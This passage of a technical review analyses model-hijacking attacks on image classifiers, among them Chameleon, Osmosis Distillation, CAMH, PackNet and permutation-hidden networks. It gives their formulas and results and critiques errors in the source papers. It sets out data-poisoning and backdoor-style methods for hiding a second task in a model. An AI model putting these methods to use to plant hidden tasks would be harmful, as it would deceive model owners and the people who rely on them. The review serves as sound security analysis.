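With the third loss, the ASR on faces rose from 65.7% to 73.7%. Some of this gain may be due to chance. In another test, the ASR was 44.7% with 10 cover images, 60.5% with 100, 73.7% with 1,000 and 65.8% with 10,000. Adding more covers should not hurt, but going from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered the ASR by about as much as the third loss had raised it. The paper gives one figure for each setting and does not show how much results vary between runs.

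### Accuracy on both tasks

The table gives the main results for a ResNet-18. "Naive ASR" is the attack success rate without camouflage, which Salem and colleagues treat as an upper limit for a hidden attack.

| Original dataset | Hijacking dataset | Attack | Clean model's accuracy | Utility | Naive ASR | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | Chameleon | 89.7% | 89.2% | 99.5% | 99.0% |
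| CelebA | MNIST | Chameleon | 80.4% | 81.6% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | Adverse Chameleon | 89.7% | 85.9% | 80.0% | 73.7% |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | Adverse Chameleon | 80.4% | 84.2% | 86.8% | 56.8% |

Utility fell by 3.8 points in the third row, which an owner might notice if they knew what accuracy to expect. Utility rose in both rows with CelebA as the original task. Salem and colleagues think the additional images acted as regularisation, keeping the network from fitting its training data too closely.

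The published figures contain several mistakes, which appear in both the NDSS paper and the preprint by Salem and colleagues. Salem's dissertation, *Adversarial Inference and Manipulation of Machine Learning Models* (2022), repeats the figures uncorrected.

One passage swaps the last two rows and gives 73.7% as the result for a CelebA model hijacked to classify CIFAR-10 photographs. The introduction, the conclusion and the later tests all give it as the result for a CIFAR-10 model hijacked to classify faces, and the paper's other figures support this. The paper puts Chameleon's score on faces, 65.7%, at 14.3 points below the naive attack's. The naive attack therefore scored 80.0% on faces, and this is the figure the paper compares with 73.7%. The naive score is also close to a clean model's 80.4% accuracy on the face task, as expected.

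For the last row, the introduction gives 58.6% and the results section gives 56.8%, probably because someone transposed two digits. The table uses the figure from the results section, which also reports the other figures for that test. The original code might show which is correct, but in *Model Hijacking*, the repository linked in the paper, Salem says only that it will be released soon.

A more serious problem affects both rows with CelebA as the original task. The CelebA model has eight classes, and the attacker sees only the winning label. One query can therefore distinguish at most eight of the ten digits, so the ASR on ten equally common digits can't exceed 80%, but the paper reports 99.5%. The naive score of 86.8% for the ten CIFAR-10 classes is impossible for the same reason. Salem and colleagues may have used only eight of the hijacking classes, or built the model with spare outputs,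 but the paper mentions neither. The two rows with CIFAR-10 as the original task don't have this problem and are better evidence.

For digits, the attack is only a little more accurate than adversarial reprogramming and HijackFL, which don't change the model. On CIFAR-10 photographs, reprogramming did better than Adverse Chameleon, although Elsayed and colleagues attacked models trained on a much wider range of images. Chameleon's advantage is that the attacker doesn't need the model's weights, but they do need to supply some of its training data.

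Salem and colleagues did not test camouflaged samples on a clean model, so it is unclear how much of the 99% comes from the poisoned training data and how much from the Camouflager. A clean CIFAR-10 classifier would probably score close to guessing if each digit were mapped to the class in the same position, because it was never trained to label a 3 as a cat. But it might still sort the camouflaged digits into fairly consistent groups, and an attacker could then choose a mapping that fits those groups, as Li and colleagues did for HijackFL.

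### How well the camouflage hides the images

Salem and colleagues measured the camouflage by taking 1,000 camouflaged samples, finding the closest original image to each within batches of 100, and averaging the distances. For digits hidden in CIFAR-10 photographs, the average was 0.51, compared with 0.93 for uncamouflaged digits. They describe this as about 82% less, but the reduction is 45%. They presumably divided the difference by 0.51 instead of 0.93. For digits hidden in CelebA faces, the distance fell from 1.2 to 0.77, which is a 36% reduction, though the paper reports 56%.

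Both figures are hard to interpret without knowing how far apart ordinary photographs are. If a CIFAR-10 image is typically 0.5 from its nearest neighbour, the camouflage is excellent, but if that distance is 0.2, the camouflaged samples stand out. The paper doesn't give this distance. It includes plots in which the camouflaged samples lie among the original images, but each plot shows only 100 samples per dataset, reduced to two dimensions.

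Salem and colleagues acknowledge that the camouflaged images have visible, unnatural marks. For future work, they suggest using a larger Camouflager, giving more weight to the visual loss, or adding a second network that penalises images for looking artificial.

### Other models and other feature extractors

The attacker doesn't know what network the owner will train, so the attack has to work on several. Against pre-trained GoogLeNet and VGG16 networks, two older image classifiers, the attack success rate stayed above 99% for digits and above 70% for faces. Utility was within one point of a clean model's.

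The choice of feature extractor matters more. When Salem and colleagues replaced MobileNetV2 with MnasNet, a faster network, the attack success rate fell to 80.7% for digits and 60.5% for faces. An attacker can't easily tell in advance which extractor will work, because testing one requires training a model like the owner's. That is practical for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 but would be less so for a large model.

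The attacker can also reuse a Camouflager. Salem and colleagues used Camouflagers they had trained with CIFAR-10 covers to hijack a classifier for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. For digits, the ASR was 99.5% and the utility was 81.8%. For faces, the ASR was 76.3% and the utility was 78.6%. They don't give a clean model's accuracy on CIFAR-100, so the effect on the original task is unknown. CIFAR-100 is also an easy test of transfer, since it and CIFAR-10 both consist of small colour photographs of everyday things and animals.

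### How much of the dataset the attacker must supply

The main experiments needed camouflaged samples to make up a very large share of the training data. The 40,000 camouflaged samples were 44% of the 90,000 images used to train the CIFAR-10 model and half of the 80,000 used to train the CelebA model.

For digits, the attack works with fewer camouflaged samples. With 10,000, or 17% of the training set, the ASR was still 99%. Salem and colleagues tried no smaller number, so fewer might be enough. The attack needed more samples for faces. Halving the samples from 40,000 to 20,000 lowered the ASR from 73.7% to 63.2% and raised utility only from 85.9% to 86.7%.

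One supplier among many would struggle to provide even 17% of a large dataset, and might not know how much of it the owner will use. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on backdoors and hidden loyalties in AI systems, describes the same difficulty for attackers who poison huge pre-training datasets. They can't control whether their data will survive filtering, whether the developer will select it for training, or whether it will have the intended effect, which the paper compares to "spray and pray". Hijacking a model this way is harder than planting a simple backdoor, because the model has to learn a whole classification task from whatever examples get through.

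The attack is more realistic when a few parties pool their data, or when the owner buys a complete dataset from one supplier. An attacker who supplies the whole dataset can choose how much of it serves the second task, but must still include enough genuine data for the model to learn the original task.

### A task with more classes than the model

The label mapping breaks down if the hijacking task has more classes than the original one. Salem and colleagues' two-query scheme gets around this by dividing the hijacking classes into groups and giving each group a coloured square as its trigger. The attacker adds every hijacking image to the training data in two forms:

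- a camouflaged sample without a square, whose label stands for the group;
- a camouflaged sample with the group's square in the corner, whose label stands for the class within the group.

An attacker could use a ten-class CIFAR-10 model to classify the 43 German traffic signs by putting signs 0 to 9 in group 0, signs 10 to 19 in group 1, and so on. To identify sign 27, the attacker first sends the image without a square. The model should answer "bird", which is class 2 and stands for group 2. The attacker then adds the square for group 2 and sends the image again. The model should now answer "horse", which is class 7, so the attacker knows that the image shows the sign numbered 7 within group 2, which is sign 27.

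Needing two correct answers doesn't explain why the ASR fell below 30% when Salem and colleagues tried the scheme on MNIST and CIFAR-10. If each answer were right 99% of the time, as in the one-query attack, both would be right 98% of the time. An ASR of 30% would mean that each answer was right only about 55% of the time, assuming the two are equally reliable and independent.

The more likely cause is a conflict in the training data. The same camouflaged digit appears under two different labels, and only the small square distinguishes the two cases. The model has to use the square to select which of two questions to answer, and then answer it from faint traces of the digit. An ordinary backdoor is much easier to learn because the square alone determines the answer. Separate accuracy figures for each query would show where the scheme fails, but the paper doesn't report them.

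### Hiding a task in a distilled dataset

In Shi and colleagues' Osmosis Distillation attack, the attacker supplies the whole training set, so they don't have to worry about their share of the data. The attacker builds the owner's distilled dataset in four steps.

**Blending.** The attacker hides the hijacking images in ordinary ones with a network called the Transporter. Like the Camouflager, it has two encoders and a decoder, and the attacker trains it with a visual loss and a semantic loss. It is based on U-Net, a design that passes fine detail directly from the encoder to the decoder. The attacker can also set the weight of each loss:

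$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_v \lVert x_c - x_o \rVert_1 + \lambda_s \lVert F(x_c) - F(x_h) \rVert_1$$

**Patch selection.** The attacker cuts each blended image into patches and keeps the most recognisable ones. Each patch $p$ with label $y$ gets a realism score,

$$S = -\ell(\phi(p), h(p)) - \ell(\phi(p), y)$$

where $\phi$ is a pre-trained classifier, $h$ is what a person would see in the patch, and $\ell$ is a penalty for disagreement. Shi and colleagues don't ask any people. They assume that a person would give a good patch the same label as the full image, in which case the two terms are the same and the score simply favours patches that the classifier finds easy. The attacker then joins the best patches into new images of the original size.

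Four patches per image worked best. With one patch, both utility and attack success rate were low, because an image built from a single crop holds too little information. With 25 patches, the pieces were so small that the model could hardly learn the original task.

With **soft labels**, the attacker gives each new image a probability for every class instead of a single label. An image might be 70% "cat", 20% "dog" and 10% spread over the other classes. This gives the model more information about each image, which helps when there are so few images.

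**Trajectory matching.** Finally, the attacker adjusts the small dataset so that training on it changes a model in the same way as training on all the blended images. They train a stand-in model on the full set and record its weights along the way. From one of these recorded points, $\theta^*_t$, they train a copy on the small dataset for $i$ steps, ending at $\hat\theta_{t+i}$. They compare this with $\theta^*_{t+g}$, the weights that the full set produced $g$ steps after the same point:

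$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{trajectory}} = \frac{\lVert \hat\theta_{t+i} - \theta^*_{t+g} \rVert_2^2}{\lVert \theta^*_t - \theta^*_{t+g} \rVert_2^2}$$

If the full set moved the weights a distance of 10, and the small dataset leaves the copy a distance of 2 from the same endpoint, the loss is 2²/10², or 0.04. A small loss means a few hundred images have nearly the same effect as tens of thousands, including on the hijacking task. When Shi and colleagues left this step out, the ASR dropped considerably and utility hardly changed.

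It isn't clear how the images are paired. The published algorithm seems to pair them by label, but the description of the experiments mentions random pairing. With pairing by label, a photograph of a cat would always hide a 3, and "cat" would be the right label for both tasks. This would avoid Chameleon's mislabelled ships and help explain how a model can learn two tasks from so few images.

Shi and colleagues also don't say whether they blended the test images before sending them to the hijacked model. If they sent plain digits, using the second task would not require the camouflage, and anyone who uploaded a digit could discover the task by accident.

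### What fifty images per class achieve

With 50 images per class, the dataset has 500 images for a ten-class task and 5,000 for a hundred-class task. In the main tests on ResNet-18 and VGG16, the ASR was above 96% for ten classes and above 64% for a hundred. With 25 images per class, the ASR stayed above 84% for ten classes, but utility fell. Shi and colleagues attribute the lower scores for hundred-class tasks to distillation, which doesn't yet work well with so many classes.

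The attack also works on networks the attacker didn't plan for. In the following test, the original task was CIFAR-10 and the hijacking task was MNIST. The attacker used a ResNet-18 for trajectory matching, and the owner fine-tuned one of four networks.

| Owner's model | ASR | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 98.8% | 67.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 97.9% | 65.7% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 97.1% | 65.4% |
| MobileNetV3 | 95.5% | 63.9% |

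The MobileNetV3 result is slightly below the 96% of the main tests, as are two VGG16 results with other feature extractors, at about 95.5%. In similar tests on a hundred-class task made from ImageNet, the ASR ranged from 60.2% to 69.6%.

The utility column needs more caution. Shi and colleagues report that hijacked models came within 1.52 points of clean ones, but they trained the clean models on distilled data too, with the same 50 images per class, so both do badly by ordinary standards. The hijacked ResNet-18 scores about 68% on CIFAR-10, whereas Salem and colleagues' clean ResNet-18 scored 89.7% after training on all 50,000 photographs at a higher resolution. The small gap between hijacked and clean models shows that an owner who has already settled for a distilled dataset wouldn't notice the hijack from the accuracy, but someone who needs a good classifier might never deploy either model.

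Shi and colleagues used the clean models only to measure utility and never tested them on the hijacking task. That test matters because the owner starts from a pre-trained model, which may already be able to do much of the second task. In the *SnatchML* tests, an untouched ImageNet ResNet-18 was enough to recognize most MNIST digits. The hundred-class ImageNet test is especially hard to interpret because its hijacking classes came from the same collection that the ResNet-18 and VGG16 had learned from, so both networks had probably learned to tell those classes apart before the attack began. Shi and colleagues give this as the reason the ASR was slightly higher there than on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller set of similar pictures.

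Anyone who reposts a distilled dataset could have altered it, even if its original author was honest. In *Poisoned Distillation*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in existing distilled datasets without access to the original data. They trained a model on the distilled set, used it to reconstruct typical examples of each class, and added the backdoor to those examples. They then updated the distilled set so that it carried the backdoor but still trained models in much the same way as before. Planting a backdoor is a simpler goal than adding a full second task, and they didn't attempt a hijack.

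## When the attacker runs the whole training

An attacker who runs the whole training doesn't need to disguise any images, because nobody else sees what goes into it. The main attack of this kind is Category-Agnostic Model Hijacking (CAMH), which He et al. published at the AI conference AAAI in 2025. "Category-agnostic" means the hijacking task can have more classes than the model has outputs.

### From the contract to the first query

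Suppose a company pays an outside firm to train a model that reads handwritten digits, and the firm wants to use the same model to recognise the 43 types of traffic sign in the GTSRB dataset.

1. The company hands over its labelled digits and sets a minimum accuracy.
2. The trainer adds its own labelled photographs of signs and trains one network on both tasks. During training, a small extra layer after the network's ten outputs turns them into 43 scores, one per sign.
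3. The trainer removes the extra layer and keeps it. The company receives an ordinary digit network with ten outputs, the same design and size as a clean one.
4. The company tests the network on digits it held back, finds the accuracy it expected, and puts the model online.
5. The trainer signs up as a customer, adds a fixed noise pattern to a photograph of a sign, and uploads it. The service returns ten scores, one per digit.
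6. The trainer runs the ten scores through the extra layer on its own computer and reads off the sign.

An attacker who uploads the model to a hub trains it the same way, but then has to find out who has deployed it. The extra layer also fits only one set of weights. If the new owner replaces the network's last layer to suit other classes, as people often do with downloaded models, the ten scores the attacker planned to read no longer exist.

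The attacker can keep the hijacking images private during training but has to send them to the owner's server in step 5. For example, anyone who checked the logs of a digit-recognition model would find noisy photographs of traffic signs.

### The layer, the noise and the training loop

Let $f_\theta$ be the network with weights $\theta$, and let $z = f_\theta(x)$ be its logits for an input $x$. The extra layer, which He and colleagues call the Synchronized Optimization Layer, computes

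$$h(z) = Wz + b$$

and the attacker takes the class with the highest result. For ten logits and 43 signs, $W$ has 43 rows of ten numbers and $b$ has 43 more, so the layer has 10 × 43 + 43 = 473 parameters. They take up less than two kilobytes, and a ResNet-18 has about 11 million.

Ordinary networks for two tasks usually split before the logits. In a ResNet-18, for example, both tasks could use the 512 features that the network computes just before its last layer. A CAMH attacker can't use those features because the service returns only the ten logits, so everything the attacker learns about the sign has to come from them.

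The noise is a single pattern $\delta$ that the attacker adds to every hijacking input. For a colour image 32 pixels wide and high, it consists of 3,072 numbers. With $\mathcal{D}_o$ for the original dataset and $\mathcal{D}_h$ for the hijacking dataset, the attacker chooses the pattern by solving

$$\min_\delta \; \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}_o, f_\theta) + \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}_h + \delta,\; h \circ f_\theta)$$

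where $\mathcal{L}$ is the average loss on a dataset. The first term doesn't contain $\delta$, so it has no influence on the choice. He and colleagues describe the noise as a way to make the hijacking data more like the original data, but the formula only rewards correct answers and doesn't measure likeness. The noise may help for a simpler reason. Every hijacking input carries the same pattern, so the network can use it to tell which task an image belongs to, much as a backdoored network uses a trigger.

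He and colleagues train the parts in turn. The conference paper refers to an appendix for the procedure, and He and colleagues print it only in the preprint. In each pass through the data, the attacker carries out three steps:

$$\theta \leftarrow \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}_o, f_\theta)$$

$$W, b \leftarrow \arg\min_{W,b} \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}_h + \delta,\; h \circ f_\theta)$$

$$\delta \leftarrow \arg\min_\delta \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}_h + \delta,\; h \circ f_\theta)$$

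The problem with this procedure as printed is that only the first step changes the network's weights, and that step uses only the original data. An attacker who followed the procedure literally would train a clean model, then fit a layer and a noise pattern to it. That would be adversarial reprogramming with a better way of reading the output, and the attacker wouldn't need to control the training.

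The main text describes something else. It says that the second step also adjusts $\theta$, so the network itself learns the hijacking task. The results support this version. In one test, He and colleagues left out both the layer and the noise, and a model whose original task was MNIST still read about 88% of the house numbers in SVHN correctly. With those two parts gone, the attacker has only the network's weights left to adjust, and a network trained on MNIST alone would be very unlikely to do so well on photographs of house numbers. They almost certainly trained the weights on both datasets, which amounts to

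$$\min_{\theta, W, b, \delta} \; \ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \ell\big(W f_\theta(x_h + \delta) + b,\; y_h\big)$$

This is the general hijacking objective with the extra layer in place of the label mapping.

For parasitic computing, CAMH is much more practical than Chameleon. The attacker adds one pattern to the image and does 430 multiplications on the model's output, and the owner's hardware does the rest of the computation. A separate ResNet-18 run on a laptop would still classify the signs more accurately.

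### How ten scores can separate 43 signs

A layer of this kind can find the nearest of any number of points. Suppose the attacker picks a target $\mu_k$ for each sign $k$, which is a list of ten logits that the network should produce for that sign. They set row $k$ of $W$ to $\mu_k$ and set $b_k = -\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2$. The score for sign $k$ is then

$$\mu_k \cdot z - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \mu_k \rVert^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z - \mu_k \rVert^2$$

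The term $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z \rVert^2$ is the same for every sign, so the sign whose target is closest to $z$ gets the highest score.

In principle, this works with a single logit. The attacker could number the signs from 0 to 42 and give sign $k$ the target $k$. If the network returns 27.3, sign 27 scores 27 × 27.3 − 27²/2 = 372.6, while sign 26 scores 371.8 and sign 28 scores 372.4. Sign 27 scores highest, but a small error in the logit would change the answer. Ten logits leave far more room to separate the signs. Even if each could only be high or low, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and the attacker needs only 43.

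The attack is limited by what the network can learn, not by its number of outputs. The network has to learn features that tell the signs apart, turn them into well-separated sets of logits, and still classify digits. The two tasks compete for the same weights but not for the same outputs, because the owner checks only the logits for digit images, which leaves the attacker free to choose the logits for sign images.

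Cerreta and Costa (2026), in *Everyone's a little bit racist*, assume the opposite. They search for changes to the input that make an untouched classifier do a second task, such as recognising a letter with a digit classifier. They reason that the second task can't have more classes than the first, since a network that separates ten digits may lack the resources to separate 26 letters. The network may lack the features, but ten outputs are enough for 26 letters if the service returns scores.

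He et al. present CAMH as the first attack to get past the limit on the number of classes. *SnatchML* had already done so in June 2024, without access to training. When it uses one reference image per class and straight-line distance, its method is the same as the formula above, with the logits of the reference images as the targets. CAMH trains the network to match its targets, while *SnatchML* has to use the logits the network already produces.

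*SnatchML* also tested how many more classes the hijacking task can have than the original task. It trained networks to recognise between two and ten of the MNIST digits, then used each one to tell apart 4, 8, 20 or 40 people in the Olivetti photographs. Accuracy fell as the ratio of people to digits rose, but in at least one case a small ResNet identified over 80% of the photographs correctly with five times as many people as digits.

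### If the service hides the logits

Many services return probabilities instead of logits, which makes the attack slightly harder. Taking logarithms gives $z_i - c$, where $c = \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$ changes from one input to the next. If the attacker feeds these logarithms into the old layer, the score for class $k$ becomes

$$\sum_i W_{ki}(z_i - c) + b_k = h_k(z) - c \sum_i W_{ki}$$

The highest-scoring sign can change, because the rows of $W$ may have different sums. The attacker can avoid this by training the layer on the logarithms from the start, or by forcing all the rows to have the same sum. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the attacker has nine independent numbers to work with instead of ten, which is still plenty to distinguish 43 signs.

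Rounding could do more damage. A class whose logit is 12 below the highest has a probability of at most 0.000006, which a service that rounds to four decimal places would return as zero. An attacker who expected this could train the network to keep its logits close together on hijacking inputs. He and colleagues assumed access to the logits and did not test probabilities or rounding.

The scheme fails for large tasks if the model returns only a label, because the extra layer would have only ten possible inputs for 43 signs. The attacker might get around this by training the network to return the first digit of the sign's number for one noise pattern and the second digit for another. Salem and colleagues got poor results from a two-query attack, but their attacker could only supply data. An attacker who runs the training might do better, though He and colleagues did not test this.

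An owner cannot prevent a hijacking task with ten classes or fewer by returning only labels. The attacker can leave out the extra layer, train the network with an ordinary label mapping and read the predicted class.

### Results for each pair of tasks

The table gives He and colleagues' exploitability ratios (ER) and attack success rates (ASR) calculated by multiplying each ratio by the clean model's accuracy in the preprint. The number of classes is in brackets.

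| Original dataset | Hijacking dataset | ER, ResNet-18 | ASR, ResNet-18 | ER, ResNet-34 | ASR, ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (10) | MNIST (10) | 98.9% | 98.2% | 99.0% | 98.2% |
| GTSRB (43) | MNIST (10) | 96.3% | 95.5% | 96.7% | 96.0% |
| MNIST (10) | SVHN (10) | 94.7% | 90.4% | 93.3% | 89.2% |
| GTSRB (43) | SVHN (10) | 94.2% | 90.0% | 96.0% | 91.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | CIFAR-10 (10) | 91.4% | 80.6% | 88.5% | 78.3% |
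| SVHN (10) | GTSRB (43) | 85.0% | 78.8% | 89.5% | 81.8% |
| MNIST (10) | GTSRB (43) | 63.5% | 58.9% | 73.3% | 66.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (10) | CIFAR-100 (100) | 65.4% | 40.2% | 69.7% | 43.2% |

Hijacking barely reduces accuracy on the original task. In every test, the hijacked models kept at least 97.3% of a clean model's accuracy. The largest relative loss was for a CIFAR-10 model hijacked to classify CIFAR-100, which dropped from about 88% to 86%. One CIFAR-100 model gained about one percentage point, which He and colleagues attribute to the additional training images. A company that had never trained a clean model on the same data would have no reason to suspect anything.

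The hijacking task loses more accuracy, especially in the last three rows, where it has more classes than the model has outputs. CAMH was designed for these cases. Its accuracy of 58.9% on 43 kinds of sign and 40.2% on 100 kinds of object is still far better than guessing. If the classes were equally common, no attack that queried a ten-class model once and used only the predicted label could reach either figure.

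He and colleagues' explanation of the weak results doesn't fit all of them. They suggest that the attack works poorly only when the hijacking task has more classes than the original task and the two datasets also look very different. This would explain why an MNIST model does worse on traffic signs than an SVHN model, which is trained on colour photographs. But the pair with the lowest accuracy in the table is CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are very similar collections. The paper's discussion also reverses this pair, naming CIFAR-100 as the original task in the weak case.

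To isolate the effect of the number of classes, they took random sets of 20, 40, 60 and 80 classes from CIFAR-100. When these were the original task and CIFAR-10 was the hijacking task, the ratio stayed above 90%. When they swapped the tasks, the ratio fell as the number of classes grew. A clean ResNet-18's accuracy also fell, from 75.3% with 20 classes to 63.3% with 80, so the hijacked model's accuracy fell faster than its ratio.

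According to the paper's summary, the ratio exceeded 85% even when the hijacking task had four times as many classes as the original task. The SVHN model with GTSRB roughly matches this, at 85.0% and 89.5%. The MNIST model with GTSRB has the same numbers of classes but reached only 63.5% and 73.3%.

CAMH also works with less hijacking data. With 30% of the data, the ratio was above 85% for SVHN and around 98% for MNIST, and adding more brought diminishing gains. For MNIST, 30% of the training set is 18,000 labelled digits, which He and colleagues call a modest amount. An attacker who wanted to recognise particular people's faces would probably have far fewer examples.

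The larger network did better on the three difficult tasks but slightly worse on two of the easier pairs. For traffic signs on an MNIST model, accuracy rose by eight points from ResNet-18 to ResNet-34. He and colleagues think bigger networks learn richer features. But they also trained the ResNet-34 for 200 passes instead of 150 and used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting. The gain could come from any of these changes.

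### Most of the accuracy comes from joint training

To see what the two special parts contribute, He and colleagues removed them one at a time from an MNIST model hijacked to read SVHN. These are the exploitability ratios:

| Parts used | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 92.23% | 88.37% |
| Noise only | 93.60% | 91.55% |
| Extra layer only | 91.97% | 91.95% |
| Both | 94.67% | 93.28% |

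Training the network on both datasets achieves most of the attack's accuracy. Adding the noise and the layer raised accuracy on the house numbers by about 2.3 points for ResNet-18 and 4.7 points for ResNet-34. He and colleagues say that the layer helps when used alone, but the ratio fell slightly for ResNet-18. They give only one figure for each setting, so it's hard to know how much of these differences is due to chance.

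The choice of tasks makes this test even less informative. MNIST and SVHN both have ten classes, so the network doesn't need an extra layer for the second task. Because those classes are the digits 0 to 9 in both datasets, training on both with matching labels just produces a network that reads digits in two styles of image, and it's no surprise that the plain method does well. A better test would pair MNIST with the traffic signs, or CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, where the attacker can't read the answer from the predicted class.

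### The same layer on a clean model

He and colleagues don't report a test that keeps the extra layer but removes the tampering. They could have trained a clean ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, frozen its weights, and fitted only the layer and the noise to CIFAR-100, which is what their printed procedure describes. If the clean model had reached 35%, the tampering would account for about five points, and if it had reached 15%, about 25 points. Removing the layer would not be a useful comparison, because the attacker needs something like it to classify 43 signs with ten outputs.

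Work on adapting models for legitimate purposes gives some idea of what to expect. Tsao, Hsiung and colleagues (2023) tested visual prompting in *AutoVP*. Visual prompting gives a frozen image model a new task using the same kind of learned border as adversarial reprogramming. One way they read the output was through a linear layer on the frozen model's logits, with the same formula as CAMH's. Using this layer with CLIP, a large model that matches images with text, they reached 93.1% accuracy on GTSRB, 92.9% on SVHN and 77.9% on CIFAR-100.

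An untouched CLIP therefore beats every hijacked network in the table on these three tasks. An attacker who found a service that returned CLIP's scores would not need to tamper with anyone's training. They would need the model's weights to fit the border, but CLIP's weights are public.

This comparison doesn't show that a clean ten-class network would do as well, because CLIP was trained on a vast range of images. Tsao and colleagues quote results for an earlier prompting method, which averaged 78.5% over twelve tasks with CLIP but only 45.2% with a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. A ResNet-18 trained on only ten kinds of object would probably do worse still. CAMH's joint training is therefore likely to help most with small, specialised models, though nobody has measured by how much.

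The same tests suggest that the input pattern matters more when the model is frozen. On SVHN, fitting a new last layer to CLIP's features without any border gave 65.4%, 27.5 points below the result with the border and the layer on the logits. In CAMH, adding the noise to joint training raised the ratio for ResNet-18 by just 1.4 points. When the attacker can change the weights, the network can adapt to the images, so they don't need an added pattern.

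### Comparisons with other attacks

He and colleagues compared CAMH with Chameleon and Adverse Chameleon. They wrote their own versions of both because Salem had not released the original code.

Both attacks were tested on a ResNet-18 using MNIST and SVHN. When an MNIST model was hijacked to classify SVHN, both had exploitability ratios below 10%. Both did better with the tasks swapped, while CAMH's ratio stayed above 94% in both directions.

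A ratio below 10% is suspiciously low. A clean ResNet-18 scores 95.5% on SVHN, so the hijacked model must have got fewer than 9.6% of the digits right, when guessing would get about 10%. Either their version of Chameleon didn't work at all on this pair, or something went wrong in testing it.

The pair is also unusually hard for Chameleon, because the attacker has to hide a colour photograph in a white digit on a plain black background, which has little detail to disguise it. Salem and colleagues used photographs as covers in all their main tests, and they added 40,000 camouflaged samples, compared with the 20,000 that He and colleagues added. The comparison shows that Chameleon can fail outside the conditions of its original tests, but one reimplementation can't show that it always fails with these datasets.

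The two attacks also suit different attackers. Someone who controls the whole training run would have no reason to use Chameleon and could instead train on both datasets openly. In the ablation, this comes within a few points of CAMH when the classes match.

Shi and colleagues later ran CAMH and Chameleon to compare them with their own attack, Osmosis Distillation. They gave the two older attacks half the usual training data and gave Osmosis Distillation 50 images per class. They report that both older attacks lost a lot of accuracy on the original task, CAMH more than Chameleon, and had lower success rates than Osmosis Distillation.

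These results are hard to reconcile with those of He and colleagues, who cut the hijacking data to 30% and still kept more than 95% of the clean model's accuracy on the original task. Part of the difference may be that Shi and colleagues reduced the training data as a whole. But half of CIFAR-10 is still 2,500 images per class, and a network trained on that many should do better on the original task than one trained on the 50 per class that their own attack used.

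Shi and colleagues' explanation suggests that they may have run a different attack from CAMH. They say Chameleon keeps more of its accuracy because it includes the clean original dataset in training. But CAMH includes it too, and the first step of every pass trains the network only on that data. If Shi and colleagues left the data out or gave it too little weight, accuracy on the original task would fall as they describe, and their results would be weak evidence of how CAMH performs with limited data.

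## Second networks stored in the same weights, and whether inspection can find them

CAMH trains one network on two tasks and reads both from the same outputs. A trainer can also separate the tasks inside the network, either by giving each task its own weights or by using the same weights in a different order for each task. Each task then loses little accuracy. But someone has to switch the model between tasks on the computer where it runs, and a customer who only sends queries can't do that.

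### Separate weights for each task

The benign version came first. Mallya and Lazebnik (2017), in *PackNet*, stored several image tasks in one network to save memory. Their method relies on pruning, which means setting a network's least important weights to zero. It has three steps:

1. Train the network on one task, set the smallest 50% or 75% of the weights in each layer to zero, and retrain briefly to recover the lost accuracy.
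2. Freeze the surviving weights and train the zeroed ones on the next task. The new task can use the frozen weights but can't change them.
3. Prune the new task's weights in the same way, and use the ones this frees for another task.

VGG-16, the main network tested, has about 134 million weights in the pruned layers. Pruning half of them frees 67 million. If the second task then keeps a quarter of the freed weights, about 50 million remain for later tasks.

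The table gives accuracies for a VGG-16 trained first on ImageNet and then on three more tasks, with 75% pruning each time. In the "new last layer only" column, the rest of the ImageNet network is unchanged, so those accuracies show how well the original features work on the new tasks.

| Task | New last layer only | Packed network | Separate network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | – | 69.1% | 71.6% |
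| 200 species of bird | 63.2% | 75.1% | 77.4% |
| 196 models of car | 43.6% | 84.3% | 86.0% |
| 102 kinds of flower | 79.5% | 90.3% | 91.4% |

Training the freed weights nearly doubled accuracy on cars, and the packed network came within 2.5 points of a separate network on every task. It took up 595 MB, compared with 2,173 MB for four separate networks. More compact designs also had weights to spare. Pruning 50% of the weights lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.45 points for ResNet-50 and 0.04 points for DenseNet-121.

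*SnatchML* lists PackNet among earlier hijacking attacks, but an attacker couldn't use PackNet to hijack a model through queries alone. Each task has its own output layer and its own mask, a record of which weights to switch on. The owner's server would have to load the attacker's mask and output layer before it could do the attacker's task. The attacker would also have to train the original task last. Otherwise, the weights added for later tasks would disrupt the original one, and the owner would need a mask too.

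### The same weights in a secret order

Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020), in *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks*, use every weight for both an original task and a hidden one. The network does the original task when its weights are in their normal order. A secret key gives a different order for the weights in each layer, and the rearranged network does the hidden task.

A layer with the weights 0.9, −0.4 and 0.1 turns the input 1, 0, 2 into 0.9 × 1 − 0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1. If the key moves the last weight to the front, the weights become 0.1, 0.9 and −0.4, and the same input gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.7. The layer now computes a different function using the same numbers stored in the file.

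The trainer looks for weights $w$ that work in both orders:

$$\min_w \; \mathcal{L}_o(f_w) + \mathcal{L}_h(f_{\pi(w)})$$

Here $\pi$ is the rearrangement, $\mathcal{L}_o$ is the loss on the original task and $\mathcal{L}_h$ is the loss on the hidden task. A program can generate the rearrangement from a short password, so an accomplice doesn't need a list of millions of positions.

Guo and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on four datasets. When the network held two classification tasks, its accuracy on each was less than one percentage point below that of a network trained for that task alone. The loss was larger, up to 1.8 points, when the network read SVHN digits by outputting a single number instead of choosing a class. The table compares networks that hold one task with networks that hold all four.

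| Dataset | Batch norm., one task | Batch norm., four tasks | Group norm., one task | Group norm., four tasks |
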